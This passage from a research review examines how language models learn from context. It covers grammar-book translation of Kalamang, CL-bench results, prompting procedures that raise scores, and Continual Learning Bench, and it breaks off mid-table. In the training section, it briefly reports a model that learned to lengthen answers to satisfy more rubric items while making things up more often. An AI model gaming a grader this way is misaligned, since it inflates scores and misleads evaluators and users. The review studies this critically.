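A child who understood "copy the second word" would find it about as easy as "copy the last word". These two models seemed to have something less general than a rule about positions. Even on the simple copying task, they did worse with tokens that were probably rarer in the training data, although a copying procedure would work equally well on any token. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor the execution of a symbolic algorithm.

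A more recent experiment also found that the choice of symbols matters. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented small languages with strict grammars. In one, a certain part of a string must be either "9 8 7" or "8 7". They showed models up to 1,024 grammatical strings, with no instructions, and tested whether the models then assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones, including some that were only slightly wrong. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same strings by adjusting their weights.

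On the language the models had studied, training the weights generally worked better than giving the models the strings in context, although a few models did almost as well in context. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, but both did well only when the new language resembled the old one. So failure to generalise far beyond the examples is not unique to in-context learning. Unlike training, in-context learning improved with model size and was sensitive to which tokens the language used. The 18 models had between 0.5 billion and 13 billion weights, so the leading models of 2026 may be less sensitive.

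Measurements inside models have not settled whether they recognise a task or learn it. Niu and colleagues tracked the part of a model's internal signal that carries the answer during their tasks. Over pretraining, this part grew and then shrank, and as models became better at using examples, they came to use a common part for different tasks. This suggests some general machinery for in-context learning, but it is only a correlation. A model may also represent a pattern from its context without using it to answer. Showing that it does use the pattern would require altering the representation and checking whether the answer changes.

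### From short examples to long documents

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose that any non-trivial case in which context improves a model's later predictions is a kind of in-context learning. By that standard, reading a manual and reading labelled reviews can both count. But the experiments on labelled examples differ from CL-bench in ways that limit what we can infer from them about the benchmark.

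Most of these experiments ask for a single label or token. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) notes that even work with very long prompts has concentrated on classification, and extends that work to mathematics and detective stories. A CL-bench answer, by contrast, has to meet a list of requirements. A document also states its rules, whereas examples leave the model to infer them. A model that can't infer "copy the second word" from a few lists might follow the same instruction if it were written down.

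Min and colleagues suspected in 2022 that written instructions, like examples, prompt a model to use abilities it already has without teaching it anything new. This can't fully explain correct answers about invented material, because a model can recognise that a question concerns an appeal deadline without knowing that the deadline in a fictional country is 30 days. Recognition can still account for part of an answer, such as its general structure and the sensible points any lawyer would make. This may be how GPT-5.4 met many of the rubric items in Chen and colleagues' test without the teaching material.

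The method behind the label experiments applies to context-learning benchmarks better than their numbers do. As a counterpart to random labels, a researcher could shuffle the penalties in a legal code, so that littering led to ten years in prison and murder to a small fine. A model that relied on what it already knew would get the answer wrong, as it would on Wu and colleagues' altered tasks.

Sensitivity to symbols could lower scores on CL-bench's invented worlds. Two legal codes could contain identical rules, one in plain English and the other with made-up names for courts, offences and officials. If large models share the weakness that Niu and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues found in smaller ones, they would score lower on the second code, partly because of the strange vocabulary rather than difficulty with new rules.

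## Looking up rules, following explanations and inferring laws from documents

A document can state a rule, illustrate it with examples, or provide only data from which the reader must infer it. A correct answer may therefore come from copying a sentence, following an explanation or inferring a law. Researchers have argued for several years over which of the three a language model does when it reads a grammar book.

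### One book about Kalamang

About 130 people in eastern Indonesia speak Kalamang. The language has almost no written texts, so models can have learned very little of it in pretraining. However, the linguist Eline Visser has published a dictionary and a 500-page grammar. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues turned this material into a test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They gave models parts of the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences between English and Kalamang. A person who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials.

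The test uses chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, so a word with a wrong ending still earns partial credit. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that models in the original study reached 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 57.0 for the human. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book at once, scored 59.1.

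A model that matches a person at translating Kalamang after reading one book gives only limited evidence that it has learned the language from its context. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, and the book contains over a thousand translated examples as well as its explanations. One example is *bal se sorat koraru*, "the dog has bitten the fish". A translator can reuse the words for "dog" and "fish" without having read how Kalamang marks the object of a verb.

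### Explanations or example sentences

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book by hand into translated sentences and word pairs, and explanatory text. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored 100 translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words, which makes it more sensitive to word order.

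| Material in the context | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations fill about four-fifths of the book, but they helped less than a word list one-ninth as long. When Gemini translated into English, adding the explanations to the examples made almost no difference. When it translated into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers supplied the examples in a cleaner format with word-by-word notes.

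Aycock and colleagues attribute the explanations' benefit to the vocabulary they contain. A passage about the suffix *-et*, for instance, includes the words *leng* ("village") and *lenget* ("villager"), and a model can pick up both without understanding the suffix. Across 17 prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt correlated with the translation score at 0.92 for translation into Kalamang and 0.93 for translation into English.

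Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though. Two of the prompts covered the same 46.3% of the Kalamang words in the test, but Gemini scored 26.6 with one and 38.9 with the other. The first prompt contained all 1,200 or so example sentences, while the second contained only a handful, which the researchers had picked because they resembled the words in the sentence to be translated. This suggests that much of Gemini's difficulty was in finding the useful examples.

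The researchers also trained a small translation model on the same example sentences. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost level with Gemini when it was given the whole book, without being trained on any explanations. It did worse than Gemini when translating into English.

These results show which parts of the book Gemini used, but not that it failed to learn. Using a thousand translated examples to work out how a language forms sentences is also learning, and most people would find it harder than following an explanation. The experiment can't show how much Gemini learned this way and how much it reused familiar words and phrases.

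Grammatical information did help on two tasks other than translation. In one, Gemini had to tell an original Kalamang sentence from a version with its words out of order. In the other, it had to label each part of a word with its meaning or function. It did best with the example sentences plus a list, taken from a database, of the language's features, such as whether it has articles. The list added up to 3 percentage points on the word-order task. On the labelling task, accuracy rose only from 45.4% to 46.1%, on a test of just 97 sentences. The book's prose did not help with labelling, where accuracy was 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone.

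Results were similar for other languages. Gemini already partly knew Guarani, and the whole book lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. *Back to School* (2024) made a comparable test of GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. Shaw and colleagues count only three for which the full grammar book improved on a dictionary and example sentences. Chuvash, a language of Russia, was a clear exception, with its score rising from 22.9 to 26.6.

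### Whether newer models follow explanations

Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1. It scored 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. The last two scores differ by less than the margin of error. They then tested the model on Kanuri, a language with millions of speakers in and around Nigeria but few digital texts, using harder sentences, such as advice on protective gear for cutting long grass. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with a dictionary and the full grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's example sentences.

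A linguist who had the dictionary and the full grammar scored 19.3 on the same kind of sentences. If a trained reader can't learn much more from the book than the model did, the model's low score may reflect the limits of grammar books as much as those of the model. Linguists write grammars like Visser's to describe a language to other linguists, not to teach it. However, this comparison includes only one linguist and 102 sentences.

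Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, found clearer evidence that explanations can work. They created new languages by enciphering French and Latin, which kept the grammar regular but made the words unrecognisable. GPT-4o-mini translated short phrases into these languages, always with the dictionary entries it needed. In one condition it also had translated examples from a grammar book, and in another it had the full excerpts, with both examples and explanations. An answer had to match the correct translation almost exactly.

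| What the phrase required | Dictionary only | With examples | With full excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plural noun | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| A plural masculine noun and adjective | 0% | 2.5% | 31% |
| A plural feminine noun and adjective | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| A verb form | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| A verb form and a plural noun | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A plural noun and a complex agreement rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for prompts that had the model reason in steps. On plural nouns, the explanations raised accuracy from 15% to 66%, so the model must have been doing more than imitating the examples. But the model quickly did much worse when it had to combine rules. Accuracy was 31% on masculine plural adjectives and 3% on feminine plurals, which needed one more change because the dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine singular. Further training on similar exercises made the model better at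 following familiar kinds of rules, raising its average over all the grammar topics from 9.5% to 62.9%, but had almost no effect on the languages made from Latin, which the training had left out.

GPT-5 could do considerably more. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, asked it to translate between invented languages using only a formal grammar, with no example translations. A rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. Other rules pair each word with its translation. On the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, GPT-5's translations were almost always exactly right. This contradicts the strongest reading of Aycock and colleagues' result, which is that models can't use a description of a language without examples.

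GPT-5's accuracy dropped sharply as grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000, and less steeply as sentences grew longer. It did about equally well whichever word order the second language used, including one found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages, so reordering words was not the main problem. Its most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting words.

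So GPT-5 often followed the abstract rule but got the word lookups wrong. Retrieval is easy when a question depends on one entry, but translating a 50-word sentence requires many lookups in a list of thousands. One mistake makes the translation wrong, just as a model fails a CL-bench task if it misses one item.

Unlike real languages, Petty and colleagues' grammars have no ambiguity and give every word a fixed translation. In real languages, a reader also has to decide which rules apply to a sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two little-documented languages, Xibe from China and Chintang from Nepal. One prompt listed the grammar rules relevant to a sentence. Another used the same rules in a step-by-step analysis that combined the words into phrases and the phrases into a sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in with meanings. On Chintang,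 the analysis raised a small Qwen3 model's translation quality by 23 points on a 100-point scale.

Pei and colleagues generated the analysis from an existing annotation of the sentence's structure, so it not only rearranged the rules but also showed the model which words belonged together. When they trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong, and translation improved much less. Models seem able to apply a grammar rule once shown where it goes, but they seem much worse at working that out themselves.

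Much of what a context adds to translation still comes from looking up words. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave models dictionary entries for languages such as Klingon, which has an invented vocabulary, and Interlingua, which borrows its words from European languages. The entries raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by an average of 9.8 points on languages with invented vocabularies and 5.1 on the others. A model can guess that *dignitate* means "dignity", but it needs a dictionary entry to translate an invented word.

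### Stated rules and inferred laws on CL-bench

Scores on CL-bench also vary with how the context presents knowledge. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, but they averaged 11.8% on empirical discovery and simulation, which was every model's lowest-scoring category.

Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between deduction, which applies a known rule, and induction, which infers a rule from evidence. Induction is likely to be harder. To apply a parking regulation, a reader has to find it and check whether its conditions hold. To infer the regulation from a pile of parking fines, the reader also has to think of possible rules, test each against all the fines and discard those that fit only by accident. A reader who overlooks one fine may accept the wrong rule.

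But the categories differ in other ways too.

| Category | Average solve rate | Rubric items per task | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 18% | 16.7 | 8,300 |
| Rule system application | 17% | 14.6 | 12,200 |
| Procedural task execution | 19% | 20.1 | 8,500 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 12% | 13.7 | 16,700 |

The number of rubric items can't explain the low score for empirical discovery, since these tasks have the fewest items and all-or-nothing scoring should therefore lower their scores least. Input length might explain it, because their inputs are about twice as long as those in the two highest-scoring categories.

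The results within categories fit the explanation less well. Within rule system application, models did poorly on new mathematical systems, even though the context states the rules. Knowing a system's axioms isn't enough to prove a theorem in it. In the empirical category, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9% of the tasks on experimental data. Like GPT-5.1, it did better on these than on the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because it already knew some of the laws involved.

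The low average comes mostly from the other two groups in that category. On observational data, GPT-5.1 solved 16.8% of tasks and most models solved fewer than 12%. On simulated environments, most solved fewer than 11%. A simulation may be hard because the model has to keep track of many changes, even if it understands every rule, so the 11.8% doesn't measure induction alone.

Models also did much worse on legal advice than on legal texts. This is a fairer comparison because the field is the same. However, one provision can answer a question about a regulation, while advice has to cover more ground, so a model has more chances to leave something out. The category results are consistent with looking things up being easier than inferring laws, but a mix of long inputs, difficult calculations and open-ended answers could produce similar scores.

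### Longer documents

Solve rates on CL-bench were lower for longer inputs. Dou and colleagues compare inputs of up to 15,000 with inputs of more than 120,000, but their statistics put the longest input at 65,000 tokens. The two figures may count different things. Either way, the average input is only 10,400 tokens, so the longest group probably contains few tasks.

On *CL-bench Life*, the solve rate was not strongly correlated with context length. Its behavioural records average 32,500 tokens, about two and a half times the average for the other two categories, and the longest context has 170,800. GPT-5.4 still did better on these records than on fragmented notes and revisions, which average 12,800.

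The difference may lie in how the documents are organised. A year of workout logs is long, but the entries look alike and a model can go through them one by one. A short folder of notes may contain three versions of the same plan, and the model has to work out which one is current. If so, the number of separate pieces an answer depends on should matter more than the number of tokens. Neither benchmark can test this, because the long and short contexts also come with different questions.

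### A test that separates retrieval from learning

Marmonier and colleagues sorted the words in their test by where they appeared in the grammar book. Some appeared in a translated example, others only in an explanation, and the rest not at all, so for those the model had to infer which rule applied. The same idea would work for other kinds of document, using a test that keeps the question and correct answer the same and varies only how the document supplies the knowledge.

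Suppose researchers invent a ferry company that charges 3 crowns per kilogram for freight, doubles the price for live animals and adds 50% on Sundays. They ask what it costs to ship a 30-kilogram goat on a Sunday. The answer is 30 × 3 × 2 × 1.5, or 270 crowns. The researchers write three versions of the company's manual.

| Version | What the manual contains | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
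| Printed answer | A price list with an entry for a 30-kilogram goat on a Sunday | Retrieval |
| Stated rule | The three pricing rules, with no examples | Finding the rules and combining them |
| Invoices only | Past invoices, none of them for a 30-kilogram animal | Inferring the rules, then applying them |

The invoices have to rule out other explanations. If the only Sunday invoice were for 20 kilograms of flour at 90 crowns, the Sunday surcharge could be either half the normal price or a flat 30 crowns. A second Sunday invoice, for 40 kilograms of flour at 180 crowns, would show that it is half the normal price. The set also needs a Sunday invoice for an animal, to show that the Sunday and animal surcharges multiply. Ten kilograms of hens would cost 90 crowns if the surcharges multiply and 75 if the company adds both to the basic price.

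Each version would come in a short form and a long form, and the long form would add tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated pages about timetables and safety drills. The rubric's only item would be the price, so that formatting couldn't affect the result. A fourth version would put the three rules directly in the question. If a model fails that version, it can't do the calculation, and its other failures aren't evidence about its ability to learn. The researchers would also change the basic price to 4 crowns throughout, including in the printed list and the invoices, which should change the answer to 360.

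With a few hundred invented companies of this kind, the pattern of scores would be fairly easy to interpret. If, at both lengths, a model did well with the printed answer and the stated rules but poorly with the invoices, its weakness would be induction. If it did well on all the short manuals and poorly on all the long ones, the main problem would be finding the relevant pages. A model that answered correctly from the invoices, and changed its answer when the price changed, would have learned a rule that appeared nowhere in the document.

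## Raising the score without changing the model

If a model with the same weights solves more tasks when a researcher asks it differently, then it could already do some of the tasks it had failed and its first score was too low, unless the new procedure did part of the task for it. For example, a model that scores higher after someone pastes the relevant rule into the question has not shown that it could find the rule. To interpret a gain, we therefore need to know whether the procedure added outside information, another model's judgement, or only more work by the same model.

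### Listing the rules before answering

Zhong and colleagues suspected that models overlook local specifications because the user's question rarely mentions them. They designed a procedure in which one model handles each task in four steps:

1. It reads the context and the task, and lists what a valid answer must satisfy, such as required fields, exact labels and the order of steps.
2. It writes an answer with the list in view.
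3. It checks the draft against every entry on the list, quoting the words that satisfy it.
4. It repairs whatever failed the check and leaves the rest alone.

The model never sees the task's rubric. All three models that the researchers tested improved.

| Model | Direct answer | With the list only | With list, check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.55% | 26.09% | 28.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.14% | 18.38% | 22.31% |
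| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.14% | 17.41% | 19.42% |

One task asks for a plan to assemble a machine part, based on a workshop conversation and eight documents. GPT-5.1's direct answer met 10 of the 19 rubric items. It chose the right torque and the right sign-off slip from two that conflicted. But it inserted an extra step, which made the later step numbers wrong, and let a trainee use an impact driver. It also gave only half of the workshop's rule for a missing wrench, which is to take the next size up and apply extra torque. With the full procedure, it met all 19 items. The rules it had missed were all in the documents.

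The gain doesn't seem to come from answers that merely appeal to the automatic judge. Three annotators compared the old and new answers on 100 tasks that had changed from failed to solved, without knowing which answer was which. They preferred the new answer in 96 cases and agreed in 92 that the new answer passed and the old one failed. They did not look at tasks that had changed from solved to failed.

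### What the controls rule out

Zhong and colleagues also ran 17 variations with GPT-5.1. These are the most informative.

| What GPT-5.1 did | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 22.55% |
| Answered with a list from another task | 19.80% |
| Answered with a generic list | 23.80% |
| Reflected on its own draft, at similar cost to the full procedure | 23.02% |
| Took a majority vote, at similar cost | 24.12% |
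| Checked and repaired its draft without a list | 24.32% |
| Wrote the list after answering, then checked and repaired | 23.67% |
| Full procedure without demonstrations | 26.67% |
| Full procedure | 28.14% |

GPT-5.1 generated about 91,600 tokens per task with the full procedure, nearly five times as many as for a direct answer. But using a similar number of tokens for reflection or voting added at most 1.6 points, so extra computation explains only a small part of the full procedure's 5.6-point gain.

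The score with another task's list shows that the content of the list matters, but instructions meant for a different task would spoil almost any answer. The generic list is therefore a fairer comparison. Before any checking or repair, GPT-5.1 scored 2.3 points higher with a list written for the task than with a generic one.

GPT-5.1 did have a little outside information when it wrote its lists, because it also saw ten rubric-style demonstrations from other tasks. These contained no facts about the task at hand, but they showed what graders tend to look for. Without them, the gain was 4.1 points instead of 5.6, so perhaps a quarter of the improvement reflects knowledge of the test rather than better use of the context.

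### Writing a rule down and then breaking it

After all four steps, GPT-5.1 still missed 18.9% of the rubric items. Zhong and colleagues report that the model's own lists covered 83% of these missed items, omitted 14.9% and contradicted 2.0%. They conclude that the model usually finds the rules, and that the main remaining problem is that it doesn't always follow them.

The 83% includes items that the lists covered only in part. For example, a list might tell the model to log every gap in a sequence of events but omit the exact warning flag the context requires. The researchers report that GPT-5.1 met 88.8% of fully covered items and 75.2% of partly covered ones. Those rates, together with the reported share of each kind, imply that its lists fully covered about 37% of the missed items and partly covered about 46%. In the partial cases, the model may never have extracted the whole rule.

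In more than a third of the misses, though, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule down and then broke it. Whether it had learned the rule depends on how we define learning. Dou and colleagues define context learning as acquiring knowledge and applying it, so by their definition it had not. But most people would say that a driver who can recite the speed limit has learned it, even if she drives too fast.

Unlike the driver, who could choose to slow down, the model may not have been able to comply. "Report every anomaly in the log" is easy to state, but following it means examining thousands of entries. A model that breaks such a rule may have understood it but lacked the care or skill to carry it out. Firestone's approach of removing a suspected obstacle helps here. With the list, the model no longer had to notice the rule itself, and the check should have caught simple forgetting, so the remaining failures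 are harder to excuse as slips.

Even if these failures should count in a benchmark, they are poor evidence that the model can't take in new material. GPT-5.1 met nearly nine in ten of the items that its lists fully covered. A typical task has about 17 items, so a model can meet items at this rate and still leave many tasks unsolved.

### Twelve methods that hardly helped

Zhong and colleagues compared their procedure with twelve existing methods, all using GPT-5.1. Seven search the context for relevant passages or reorganise it, for example as a tree of summaries or a graph of linked facts. Two have the model criticise its draft or write itself guidelines, and three have it write a checklist or verify its answer. The twelve methods scored between 19.00% and 23.33%, and the best scored only 0.78 points higher than a direct answer.

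The weak results for search are not surprising. GPT-5.1 can easily read the inputs in full, so selecting passages adds little and may discard a rule needed for the answer.

However, the comparison probably covers far fewer tasks than the 1,899 on which the researchers say they ran every method. The Self-RAG method scored 24.07%, 17.98%, 21.43% and 15.15% in the four categories, which matches 26 of 108, 16 of 89, 15 of 70 and 5 of 33. Nearly all the category scores for the other eleven methods also fit these four totals, which add up to 300 tasks.

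With 300 tasks, a score of about 22% has a standard error of 2.4 points. A method that raised the true solve rate to 26% could easily score 23% by chance. If all twelve methods ran on the same 300 tasks and those tasks were slightly harder than average, all twelve would look worse than they are. Some of the controls may have the same problem, because the scores for the late list and for the procedure without demonstrations also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300.

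There are other inconsistencies. The category scores for one method, RankGPT, average about 18%, but its reported overall score is 22.33%. Another method scores 23.00% in one table and 24.00% in another.

The result for Agentic Rubrics is the most puzzling. GPT-5.1 derives a private checklist from the task and context and then answers with it, which is almost the same as the first two steps of Zhong and colleagues' own procedure. This method scored 20.33%, whereas their list alone, without demonstrations, scored 25.01%. Either the exact wording of the instructions matters a great deal or the smaller sample distorted the comparison. The evidence that none of the twelve methods comes close to 28.14% is reasonably good, but it is much less certain that they give almost no benefit.

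### Practice and careful revision

A model can also study a context before it sees the real questions. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write practice tasks and rubrics about a context while another copy tried to solve the tasks. After each round, the model revised its notes on the context to address its failures. After five rounds of five tasks each, the procedure selected the version of the notes that worked best on a mix of easy and hard practice tasks. The model then used those notes for the CL-bench tasks.

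The notes raised GPT-5.1's solve rate from 21.1% to 25.8%, GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Notes that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single pass, without practice, added only 1.0 point. More practice did not always help. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with its notes from the first round but 14.7% with those from the fifth, apparently because the practice tasks had become too extreme.

GPT-5.1 judged the practice answers for every model, so GPT-4.1 had help from a stronger model. GPT-5.1 did not, although it practised against the same judge that graded its final answers. Its improvement is therefore fairly good evidence that it could get more out of these contexts than its first score indicated.

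Revision can also do harm, because a model that fixes one item and breaks another gains nothing under all-or-nothing scoring. Jin and colleagues designed ContextGuard to prevent this. The model sorts its draft into requirements it has met, facts it has used correctly, things it may have missed and things that may be wrong. It then revises only the last two. If the revision deletes too much, the procedure goes back to the draft.

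ContextGuard raised Qwen3.5-4B's solve rate from 9.64% to 13.85%, while ordinary self-revision raised it only to 10.48%. Without the instruction to protect correct content, ContextGuard's score fell to 11.06%. On the 133 longest inputs, the model solved seven tasks without revision, four after ordinary revision and eleven with ContextGuard. These counts are small, but they fit the idea that careless revision damages correct content.

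Part of ContextGuard's gain comes from knowledge of the benchmark. The procedure uses CL-bench's category labels to decide what to check, such as the order of steps in procedural tasks. Without these specialised checks, it scored 12.84%. Jin and colleagues used a different judge, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.1.

### More reasoning

The simplest change is to let a model reason for longer. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7% at high effort. The gain was larger on management tasks and experimental data, at 5.9 points each. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several types of task and did worse on some.

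A gain of 2.5 points is about as large as the differences between studies. GPT-5.1 with no special procedure has scored 21.1%, 21.2%, 22.55% and 23.7%, depending on the reasoning setting and who ran the test. Small improvements therefore mean little unless the same researchers measured both scores in the same way.

### Training models to learn from context

Training changes the model, so it can't show what the original could already do. It can show how hard the weakness is to fix.

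Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 9,625 questions about 3,515 public documents. They changed names and numbers in the documents so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. A much larger model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, answered each question with and without the document. They kept a question only if the larger model met at least 60% of the rubric items with the document and at most 30% without it.

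Training the smaller model to imitate the larger model's reasoning and answers raised its solve rate on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training that rewarded it for each rubric item it met raised the rate to 24.6%, slightly above the larger model's 23.9%.

The researchers also sorted CL-bench's 500 contexts by origin. They classified more than half as public documents and just over a third as fictional.

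| Type of context | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Fictional or unclear | 17.5% | 32.9% |

This sorting is unofficial, and the tasks on public documents may be harder. But even before training, this model did better on invented material, where its memory could help least. That result answers an objection to the nascent-capacity argument, namely that models might succeed mainly on material they already knew.

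The speed of the improvement suggests that the model mostly learned better habits. With only 1,000 training examples, it reached 20.2%, achieving about 70% of the first stage's gain. It also improved from 57.7% to 71.7% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, so some of its progress on CL-bench may come from meeting requirements more carefully. However, the examples contained a stronger model's reasoning, and the smaller model may have learned some real skill from it. When trained only on rewards, with no reasoning to imitate, it reached just 16.9%.

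As a side effect, the rewards lengthened the median answer from about 1,500 tokens to 2,600, and the model more often failed rubric items about not making things up. It seems to have learned to write longer answers to satisfy more of the rubric.

*Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of training example matters. It trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 4,200 invented problems. Training on correct answers alone barely raised the model's score, from 9.06% to 9.32%. Examples in which a stronger model first extracted the relevant rules and then reasoned from them raised it to 12.85%. When the stronger model had seen the answer before writing its reasoning, the score fell to 8.59%, perhaps because the stronger model was justifying a known answer instead of working one out.

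In the statistical test, the trained model solved 143 tasks that the original had failed, but it failed 83 of the about 172 tasks that the original had solved, or almost half. Training may have damaged some abilities, but much of this turnover is probably the inconsistency that also appears when an unchanged model repeats a task.

### How much of the gap closes

Zhong and colleagues' procedure produced the largest gain for GPT-5.1, but it closed only about 7% of the gap between the model's original score and 100%. It closed about 15% of the gap to 60%, a rough estimate of what a careful professional would score.

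The improvement looks larger when measured by individual items. GPT-5.1's share of missed items fell from 24.0% to 18.9%, a drop of about a fifth. But the net gain was about 106 tasks, and GPT-5.1 had originally failed 281 tasks by a single item. The procedure therefore did not fix even all the near misses, which should have been the easiest.

The gains from the different procedures can't be added together, because the procedures probably fix many of the same mistakes. A better procedure might score higher, so 28.14% is a minimum for what GPT-5.1 can do with these contexts. The launch score understated the model's ability, but about 1,365 of the 1,899 tasks remained unsolved even after the model had listed the rules, checked its answer and repaired it.

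## Measuring improvement over a sequence of tasks

In everyday speech, someone has learned a job if she does it better in her third month than in her first week. By this definition, a system learns when its work on earlier tasks improves its performance on later ones.

A single solve rate can't show this kind of learning, because it mixes what a system learned with what it could already do. Suppose two systems each answer 20 questions about an unfamiliar database. The first gets eight right in each half. The second gets two right in the first half and eight in the second. The first has the higher score, but only the second improved, possibly because the later questions were easier. To check, a researcher would need to test the second system on the later questions without showing it the earlier ones. CL-bench includes no such test, although just over half of its tasks come in sequences.

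### Six tasks with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) builds this comparison into a test. It has no connection with CL-bench, despite the similar name. It has six long tasks for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Each task is a series of problems that share a hidden structure, which an agent can discover only by working on the problems.

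| Task | Problems | What an agent can discover | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels exist, including those now silent | Reporting the right frequencies |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug fixes | How two software projects are organised | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Cohort studies | 20 patient datasets | What predicts survival in an invented disease | Accurate survival estimates |
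| Database exploration | 40 questions | What obscure column names and units mean | A correct answer with few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | Winning chips |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate forecasts |

In the database, for example, prices for electronics are in cents and all other prices are in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers rename a table and change some formats, so an agent also has to notice that part of what it knew is out of date.

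### How to calculate the gain

Asawa and colleagues ran each system in two ways. In one, it kept its experience from problem to problem. In the other, it started every problem afresh. The gain is the difference in reward:

gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

Because the same system attempts the same problems both times, its existing skill and the difficulty of each problem largely cancel out. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

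normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

On the database task, a wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 minus the share of the 15 permitted queries that the agent used. If an agent needs four queries without experience but only one after learning the table names, its reward rises from 11/15 to 14/15, a gain of 0.20. Over all 40 questions, Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without, so its normalised gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44%.

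The normalised gain can in theory reach 100%, but no learner could achieve that here because it would have to answer all 40 questions, including the first, without a query. Even an agent that knew the database's layout in advance would normally need one query per answer, which would cap Claude Code's gain at about 92%. An agent that has to discover the layout would gain less. The human score is unknown, although Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the test's leaderboard page, mentions work on a human baseline for some tasks.

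### Plain history against dedicated memory

The simplest method Asawa and colleagues tested keeps the full history in the model's context. In others, the model keeps a notepad or uses a memory system that selects what to store. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The table shows nine of the twelve systems, with normalised gains averaged over the six tasks.

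| Method and model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
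| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

In October 2026, the leaderboard listed only the twelve systems it launched with, so it had no results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory. This conclusion holds for the top system, and ACE performed poorly for its price. But Mem0 matched full history on gain when both used GPT-5.4, and the notepad did better than full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

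Later work also limits the conclusion. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) mixed the six tasks with banking problems in a single stream. A system that sorted problems into groups, and chose a type of memory for each group, beat a single shared history at 65–72% lower cost. It also beat keeping a separate plain history for each group, so sorting alone doesn't explain the improvement. A shared history is at a particular disadvantage in a mixed stream because most of it is irrelevant to the current problem.

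### Where the gain came from

The 25.4% average for the top system conceals large differences between tasks. The rewards that Asawa and colleagues report imply these normalised gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history:

| Task | Normalised gain |
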